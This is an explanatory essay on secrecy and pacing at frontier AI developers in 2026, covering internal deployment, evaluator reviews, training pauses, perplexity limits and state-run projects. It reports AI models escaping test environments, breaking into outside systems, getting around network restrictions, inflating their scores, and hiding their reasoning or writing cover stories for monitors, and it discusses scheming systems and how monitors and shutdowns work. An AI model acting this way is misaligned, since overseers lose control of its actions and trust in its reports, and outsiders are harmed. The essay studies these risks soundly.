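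Choosing disasters as examples can mislead in the same way, by arousing dread instead of lending authority. The best defence of these comparisons is that organisations fail in similar ways whatever they are building. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how NASA's engineers came to accept damage to the space shuttle's seals because earlier flights had survived it, until Challenger broke apart in 1986. Investigators found that NASA had accepted falling foam in much the same way, which contributed to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Los Alamos scientists kept testing plutonium by hand after such a test had killed a colleague, and Mayak's staff tolerated broken instruments on tanks of hot waste. These resemblances justify asking who in an AI project hears bad news and who can stop the work, but they provide no evidence about how dangerous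 the AI itself would be.

None of these technologies improved itself, so their overseers could act slowly and still face the same problem. Mayak's staff took 30 months to make their first measurements of the river. In the earlier example with r = 1.5, all the doublings of AI software take 29 months in total.

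## How much of frontier AI development is hidden from outsiders now?

Today's frontier developers are far more open than Mayak was. They sell products, publish long safety reports and have begun to show a few evaluators confidential data. But their staff use the strongest systems before the public hears of them, and may keep using some that are never released. Outsiders learn about these systems from anonymous employees, company announcements and the evaluators, all of which indicate that the hidden systems are stronger than the public ones. Outsiders have a harder time establishing how much stronger these systems are and how safe they are.

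### Why a company would keep its best system to itself

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argued that the world's most advanced AI would be used first inside the companies that built it. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a system that can do part of their job helps the leading company extend its lead. Selling the system would give competitors the same help. Stix and colleagues therefore expected companies to cut back public releases for competitive gain, and thought some systems might only ever be used internally.

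For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger questioned 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked for frontier developers, four had previously worked for one, and most of the others were academics. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep advanced coding and research systems for their own use.

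Twelve of the researchers mentioned competitive advantage. Ten mentioned the shortage of computing power, because chips that are serving customers can't be used for research at the same time. One thought that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, a company that sold that computing to customers for $150,000 would make $50,000 but give up research worth $1 million. Six raised security, including the risk that a competitor would train its own model on a released model's answers, which is called distillation.

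However, ten of the researchers thought financial pressure would force companies to release their models. A start-up founder among them pointed out that developers "need to raise another $20 billion every year", which is easier if sales are growing. Seven thought governments might stop companies from keeping such systems to themselves.

The group was less united than the figure of 17 out of 25 suggests. Field and colleagues also sorted the answers to a narrower question, whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 people who answered clearly, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or circumstances. The researchers who took part were also a small share of the 182 invited, and those who already worried about the subject may have been more willing to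 talk.

Companies can keep some models secret and still sell others. One participant expected them to train a large model, never release it, and use it to train the cheaper models they sell. Anthropic and OpenAI now sell strong models while holding back stronger ones, whether or not they use the stronger ones for training.

### What could go wrong out of sight

An AI system used only inside the company that developed it has at most a few thousand users, all of them employees, while a popular product has millions who may notice a fault and complain.

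Stix and colleagues worry most about "scheming" systems, which covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. If a company unknowingly used a scheming system to help train its successor, or even to replace safety researchers, the system would gain access to computing power and influence over later models. The company would also be relying on it to detect its own scheming. In their second scenario, the AI obeys, but an intelligence explosion inside the company gives its owners enormous power before any government notices, which could disrupt democratic institutions, much as Forethought fears.

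Both scenarios were projections. Stix and colleagues thought internal systems might have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than those on sale, but acknowledged that there was no public evidence of how carefully companies handled the internal ones.

The gap between AI companies' internal models and their public ones can widen even if nobody decides to hide more. Suppose a company always releases a model four months after its staff start using it, so the public is four months of progress behind. If research becomes twice as fast and the delay stays the same, the public will be behind by what used to be eight months of progress. Even if the company shortened the delay to three months, the public would still be behind by six months of progress at the old pace.

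A released model can also do more for its developer than for anyone else. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, says companies run their AI with about 10,000 times the computing power available to the public. The figure is rough and comes from a social-media post, but outsiders who test a model on a small budget could easily underestimate what it does inside the company.

### What employees say

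*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, cites more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They describe unreleased models far more powerful than anything the companies have released, and say these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees, they say, no longer believe the models can be sold safely. Some insiders think researchers will find a solution, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. The companies have also debated whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

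According to these sources, the models are also becoming harder to monitor. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning completely or written a cover story for the people monitoring them. Losing access to this reasoning would be serious, because in Epoch AI's experiment with invented training methods, the written reasoning showed that the models knew they were inflating their scores.

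Accounts from two dozen people are enough to establish that there is real alarm inside the companies, but not how common it is among thousands of employees. The most worried are the most likely to call a journalist, and not all of the sources work for the two companies. Several also said that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, but executives might dispute this with information their staff don't have.

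Outsiders can check some of what the article says about the models' abilities. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and people can check a proof without having seen the system that found it. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. These results are strong evidence that the hidden models are very capable, but they don't show whether anyone can control the models.

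Neither company's reply disputed that it had stronger models than those it had released. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security, and added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Stix and colleagues would agree with that statement. Withholding a model from sale looks cautious from outside, but it may therefore leave the main danger in place.

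Companies can benefit from rumours about astonishing secret models, as Khrushchev did from rumours about missiles. They have less to gain from rumours that they can't control the models, so that part of the story is more believable. The employees also knew what they were building, unlike most workers at Hanford, so they had something to expose. But a regulator could do little with their anonymous warnings unless it could then ask for the test results.

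### When tests affected people outside

In 2026, AI models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. According to Mills, unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR has since published a brief independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved in that incident.

According to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), AI agents had escaped their test environments and taken unauthorised actions in three major cases by September. One happened during a security evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, so companies are not the only ones who can lose control of a test. In another, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki. They were active there by 26 May, but the public didn't learn of it until early September. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known for many months before that.

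All these cases affected somebody outside the company or institute, who could in principle have noticed and complained. If a model gets around a restriction without leaving its developer's own computers, no outsider is affected. The number of public incidents is therefore a poor guide to how often models escape their restrictions, and a developer that contained its tests better would have fewer incidents that outsiders could discover.

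### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's writing about its research allows an unusually clear comparison between what a company told the public and what it told an evaluator. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. METR later received a private version, and Brinsa describes how the two differed on whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. The table also includes what came out in November.

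| Date | Where | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public report | AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | The private version | The central estimate was just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| Early November | Anthropic's filing for its sale of shares | The company "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration |
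| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | The models of 15 July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already |

The factor of 2 matters because it is part of the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra explains that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating the work rather than from more computing power or other inputs. After reading METR's assessment of October's pace, Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed this threshold.

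Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR thought it would have been more informative for Anthropic to describe the result as about 2 instead of below 2. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in such measurements.

Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate, and the company leaned towards a lower number. But the sentence was still misleading, because readers of the public version alone could reasonably have concluded that the threshold was some way off, while the private version left open the possibility that the company had already reached a factor of 2. The public didn't learn of that possibility until METR's review almost twelve weeks later.

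The November filing is also a company statement, but it is somewhat more credible because misleading investors can be expensive. The word "may" makes it somewhat weaker evidence, because companies selling shares have good legal reasons to mention every risk they can think of.

METR's view that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe is consistent with what the employees told Axios four months later. The employees were describing the newest unreleased models, and a model can be too unsafe to sell but still unlikely to cause a catastrophe inside the company.

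Anthropic itself was unaware of some dangers. ai.rud.is' blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter meant to catch dangerous uses. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and the company worsened one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk as a result. The disclosure is to Anthropic's credit, but even a complete and honest company report may not be enough, since a company can only report the faults it has found.

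### What outsiders can see now

Companies disclose much more about their internal work than they did in 2024. The International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 and quoted by Stix and colleagues, said, "Very little is publicly known about internal deployments." One of the few figures available then came from Google, which said that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code.

By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's main software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic has also published the share of its model research that Claude leads, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic released other internal data for the first time. The company chose, defined and measured all of these figures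 itself. Journalists still treat a view from outside as unusual. In *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, Perrigo (2026) introduced an October report on self-improving AI as "a rare look" at the companies' work.

In a bigger change, evaluators have started to examine how companies use AI internally. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the use of two Claude models inside Anthropic as well as by customers. It dealt with sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. METR (2026) also reviewed a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and received an unredacted copy. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of whether AI agents working inside the companies could start operating outside their control.

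These reviews have caught mistakes. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument, in its February 2026 report, that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

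METR's more basic objection to the February argument was that it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating all of it. By the autumn, METR was measuring such a speedup at Anthropic. METR would probably have rejected the February report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. That absence is informative because thousands of outsiders have used the model, but it would not be evidence about a model that never leaves the company.

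Evaluators have worked under very different terms. In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it. Anthropic did neither, and prompted only minor changes to wording and method.

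METR had far better access for its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, but there Anthropic used its right to redact, and METR had to leave out the best of what it saw. The evaluators with less access had been able to publish everything they wrote. METR found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep confidential. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and METR said that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

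Anthropic can also decide whether most of this scrutiny happens. It could decline individual requests for data during METR's assessment. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, can request an outside review of the risk report. The Trust had not done so as of the August report, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Even limited access can change what outsiders believe. Mowshowitz's article on METR's assessment reports that including recent unreleased models, as well as public ones, raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If well-informed people underestimated the pace at the company that had disclosed the most to METR, their guesses about more secretive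 developers deserve less confidence.

METR has published no comparable measurement of research speed at OpenAI, Google or Meta. The February and March study of four companies did not include Elon Musk's xAI, which Field and colleagues count among the five frontier developers, or Safe Superintelligence, which at last report had no product that outsiders could test.

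## Have AI developers been able to slow themselves down?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted training of advanced models while competing for the same customers and, reportedly, preparing to sell shares to the public. Developers can therefore stop despite competition, at least for a few weeks. But these pauses were partial, and they followed accidents that the companies would have had to deal with anyway.

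### OpenAI's two pauses

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It then found early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might cross the highest cybersecurity threshold in its safety policy.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, which comes after a model has learned to predict text, the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. After the two weeks, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, along with many Astra jobs that it had not yet moved to more secure systems. Smaller training runs continued.

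OpenAI also changed its rules to require monitoring of every training and test run in which models used tools, which it had not done before. Automatic detectors would inspect a model's internal activity at every step and flag anything suspicious. Staff were expected to pause the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

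An accident tested these rules a month later, on 20 September, when an internal research model got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

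This time OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume after checking its repairs and testing its defences again by attacking them. It stopped training the model involved for good and planned a new run.

By the time OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November, it was training its frontier models without live internet access and continually using its strongest models to test the barriers. It required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release. A central system could halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Work would also stop automatically if monitors detected that a model had reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

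A working 35-second shutdown could have ended the September run in less than 20 minutes instead of nearly three hours, if staff had given the order as soon as they saw the alert. The pauses therefore led to real repairs. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop, whether the repairs were good enough and when to start again.

### Whether rivals paused too

Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July, including one during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic revealed the pause only around the start of September. OpenAI had also announced its August pause after the fact. So neither company seems to have waited for a public promise from the other before pausing.

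No other leading developer had disclosed a pause when Nolan wrote. According to Huamani and Ortutay, Elon Musk had said in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as his company improved its Grok models. On 29 November, Google DeepMind attributed the progress of its Gemini models to self-improvement.

The next day, Anthropic announced a delay, though no accident had forced it to. In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company had postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to protect the models from theft and make them behave as intended more reliably. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and was moving more than 100 technical staff, including some of its most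 senior capabilities researchers, to safety and security work.

Anthropic also committed to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving later models. The wait adds about 8 per cent to a six-month development cycle and 23 per cent to a two-month one. Even if every model had to help build the next, the rule would still allow up to 26 generations a year. Older models can keep doing research during the wait. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the waiting period an experiment and said it might get longer.

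The November delay is better evidence of restraint than the summer pauses, because Anthropic could have carried on. But the delay applies only to pretraining of the next generation, and a model that Anthropic doesn't release can still be dangerous inside the company.

### What makes stopping expensive

Developers have promised to spend enormous sums, and they need growing sales to pay for it. Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. At that rate, covering the commitments would take all of its revenue for thirteen years. Quarterly revenue growth had already slowed to 47 per cent, from 144 per cent the quarter before,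 and Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million.

The commitments don't oblige Anthropic to use its computers for training, though. During a training pause, a company can use the same chips to serve customers or test safety. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A brief pause could even bring in money for such a company by freeing chips to serve more customers. The financial pressure grows later, when customers start leaving for a rival's better model and investors doubt that sales will keep rising.

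Investors did not prevent Anthropic's six-week delay. The company sold shares to the public on 19 November, and Amodei announced the delay eleven days later. That is too little time to tell how shareholders would react to a year of weak growth.

Developers probably fear losing their rank more than losing a few weeks' sales. In a passage that Constantin quotes, Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers. If its rivals carry on at the same pace, a company that is three months ahead loses half its lead by stopping for six weeks, and ends up three months behind by stopping for six months. The loss is greater if the company's models would have helped with its research during the pause.

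Researchers who want to work on the strongest systems may leave a company that stops building them. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that caution can also attract staff. He writes that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies take much more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". This is his own account of his recruitment strategy, but departures did put pressure on OpenAI. In September, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers, Altman told staff that he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals.

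### Who inside a company can make it stop

A safety policy can commit a company to precautions before it knows how much a delay will cost. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches "High" until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

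Under the policy, OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, so it slowed the release and added monitoring whenever the model used tools. It still launched Astra by 11 September. The policy did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes. OpenAI had been watching for dangerous abilities without monitoring all the places where its existing models could use them. It has since acknowledged needing rules broader than the framework.

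OpenAI's leaders can also reject the safeguards that their internal safety advisers recommend, though a committee of the board oversees their decisions. A threshold therefore restrains the company only if the leaders agree that a model has crossed it or the board is willing to overrule them.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. A later review by a law firm found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about safety or the pace of development, but the episode shows that a board's legal power may be of little use if the staff and a major investor side with the chief executive.

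Employees can also use that power in favour of caution. In July 2026, after the summer's accidents, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help create a way to slow frontier AI if necessary, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. Roon, a commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, called the training pauses a possible "success story" for the letter. It may have contributed to the pauses, but the companies also had security holes to close. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so not all of them were dissenters.

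Employees who disagree with a company's leaders have a harder time slowing it down. They can reveal what the company is doing, but somebody else has to make it stop. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him his valuable shares. After journalists exposed the terms, OpenAI dropped them and released former employees from such promises. Kokotajlo and the others who spoke up made it easier to warn the public, but OpenAI did not slow down.

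### From private caution to shared limits

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September 2026. He proposed that companies give resident outside evaluators employee-like access, and that democratic governments and the industry together control the pace of AI. He also proposed that the United States seek an understanding with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and has since begun working with them.

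None of these developers was offering to stop altogether. In his November essay, Amodei says that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI still planned to create an automated AI researcher by March 2028, although it said that any decision to pursue rapid self-improvement must depend on human control and "informed democratic choices".

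On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a series of steps, with developers required to show adequate safeguards before each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Altman said the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow", according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

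### Limiting how well a model predicts text

Shared limits need a shared measure. Pachocki had suggested one earlier that month: perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

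Under Pachocki's plan, developers would promise not to go below a certain level of perplexity until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. The natural logarithm of perplexity is also called pretraining loss.

Log-perplexity, which falls as AI systems improve at prediction, remains a useful measure even though many ordinary tests have become too easy for them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI released for 13 models, measured on its own private code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

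On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to OpenAI's proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but named three drawbacks. One is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his examples in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

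Kaplan also warned that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without making its model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z, but would predict ordinary text badly whenever a Z came up. If a model gives one correct token in a hundred only a tenth of the probability it otherwise would, log-perplexity rises by ln 10 / 100, or 0.023, which would hide a whole year's progress at the old rate.

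Kaplan still worries that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Even developers who honestly obeyed a perplexity limit could still make rapid progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, ability rose 52 per cent as fast as at the frontier of open models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort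 into everything else, so they could progress faster than his figure suggests.

Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would be worth having alongside stronger measures. Kaplan would also track how capable fully trained models are, how well they evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These quantities are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to measure. Anthropic and METR, for example, could not agree on how to describe a speed-up of 1.97.

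### Trust, proof and competition law

The exchange of loss figures was a small success. OpenAI published data that gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Kokotajlo's response, "More than Anthropic did!" Anthropic published its own curve within weeks, so rivals can apparently copy each other's openness as well as their haste.

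A promise to stay above a limit would require more trust than this. Outsiders can't recalculate OpenAI's figures without its models and private code, and a company could leave its best model off the list. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards, told Nolan that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Evaluators based inside the company could provide some of the proof, if they can see every large training run and the company can't remove them when they find a problem.

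American competition law makes it risky for rivals to negotiate such limits privately. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which they say would make subscriptions less valuable. They object to a private agreement among the strongest competitors, which their lawyer said would leave safety in the hands of self-interested companies, but not to each company slowing down on its own.

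Even people who want AI to slow down have some reason to take the objection seriously, because companies could use a safety agreement to save money on research or keep out smaller rivals. But the plaintiffs would have to prove that an agreement existed, and public statements of support on the same day fall well short of a detailed bargain. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between companies, "or at least enable" them. Until it does, each company can safely adopt limits by itself, but will have trouble getting the assurance from rivals that would make strict limits bearable.

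### Would a long pause hold?

OpenAI paused twice, each time to complete a repair, and the first pause lasted only two weeks. A company that sells AI to other businesses needs models that don't break into its customers' computers, so stopping to fix such a fault protects sales as well as the public. Anthropic was dealing with similar faults at about the same time, so neither company gave the other much of an advantage.

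A long pause would lack most of these conditions. Suppose a developer's next model works well and customers want it, but researchers can't tell whether it is hiding its intentions. Nobody knows how long the research to find out would take. The developer's rivals may not have the same doubts, and it loses ground to them every month it waits. At the rate implied by OpenAI's recent loss figures, a six-week delay forgoes as much progress as a ten-month delay would have before 2026. The developer's leaders would have to keep defending the pause to investors and impatient staff, and losing the argument once would end it.

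No frontier developer is known to have faced that choice and waited many months. Anthropic's current delay could come closest, because Amodei has promised to extend it if he is not satisfied with the company's progress by January.

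## Would a secret state-run project be safer?

The best reasons for putting the most advanced AI into a single state-run project are that a government could guard the work better than companies do, and could order every developer in its country to stop at once, whereas a company that stops for long loses ground to its rivals. The main objection is that no government could hide a project this large, and rival states might respond by racing harder or attacking the project.

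### The proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state-run project in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Its chapter *IV. The Project* is mainly a prediction. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, after a frightening demonstration of what AI could do or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading companies. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He expected the companies to merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture, rather than be seized by the government, and to work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he had by then founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he had a financial interest in the rapid progress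 he was forecasting.

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a similar idea. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill the government's orders before anyone else's. All twelve commissioners approved the report. The recommendation doesn't specify a budget, safety conditions or who would control the result.

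Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, tried to fill in such details. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They would probably put the Department of Energy in charge, because it has experience with supercomputers, energy and nuclear security. But most of the energy and security specialists they consulted, some of them government officials, thought the government would be bad at running such a project from day to day. In Harris and Harris's plan, companies would still build the AI, and private investors would pay for much of it in return for profits from any models that were safe to sell. The government would supervise the project and pay for security, oversight and research on controlling the AI.

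### What a government could add

The strongest argument for a secret state-run project is that it could better protect AI models from theft. Harris and Harris believe that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. They quote a researcher who said a running joke at his company was that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab". They argue that the United States has no lead if a rival can copy each new model. A government could vet researchers, watch for foreign agents and put armed guards around the data centres.

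Readers can't check much of this, because the sources are anonymous and the published version is heavily redacted. It is still plausible that no company could hold off a determined foreign intelligence service by itself. But army security did not keep Soviet spies out of Los Alamos, so a government project would more likely delay theft than prevent it.

A merger would also end the rivalry between domestic companies. In the 2013 race model, suppose two American companies are 0.05 apart, with an enmity of 0.5, and a Chinese developer is 0.2 behind the leader. The leading company can keep a safety level of only 0.1. If the two companies merge, their nearest rival is the Chinese developer, and the merged project can keep a safety level of 0.2 even if enmity between the two countries is as high as 1. But if the merger alarms China enough to start a crash programme that halves the gap, the safety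 level falls back to 0.1.

Aschenbrenner's third argument is that superintelligence would be a weapon, and that democracies don't let company chief executives command weapons. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested." He would tell Congress about the project, unlike the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm its senior officials. Harris and Harris want several people to approve each major decision, and a rule that nobody may question a dangerously persuasive AI alone.

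Finally, a project that was well ahead could use some of its lead for safety. Aschenbrenner imagines its leaders learning that the next system might go wrong and wondering whether to delay training by three months, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the current one. He says he isn't confident that a government would handle this well. A lead makes such a delay possible, but the project's leaders would still have to choose it, and a state-run project would be about as careful as the government that ran it. The leaders of the Manhattan Project did not slow down when Germany dropped out of the race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the Trump administration has announced a goal of "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

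### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, do not try to show that superintelligence is possible or hard to control. They take two beliefs that people use to justify a race and argue that the same beliefs make racing self-defeating:

1. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage over every other state.
2. States are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do.

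For the first belief to be true, the advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because other states could keep up if AI improved armies gradually. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by finding every enemy submarine or stopping every missile. Rendall and colleagues note that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligence. If he is right, a state has much less reason to race, and its rivals much less reason to attack it. Katzke and Futerman's argument also doesn't apply to people who want to be ahead for a smaller advantage, such as better cyberweapons, though a smaller advantage would justify less risk.

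The second belief may be wrong simply because politicians who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and then they would neither race nor attack. Katzke and Futerman reply that if China's leaders are unaware of the danger, the United States has no reason to race. This doesn't quite follow, since American leaders might hope to finish before China noticed, though that would depend on China ignoring some of the largest construction sites in the world.

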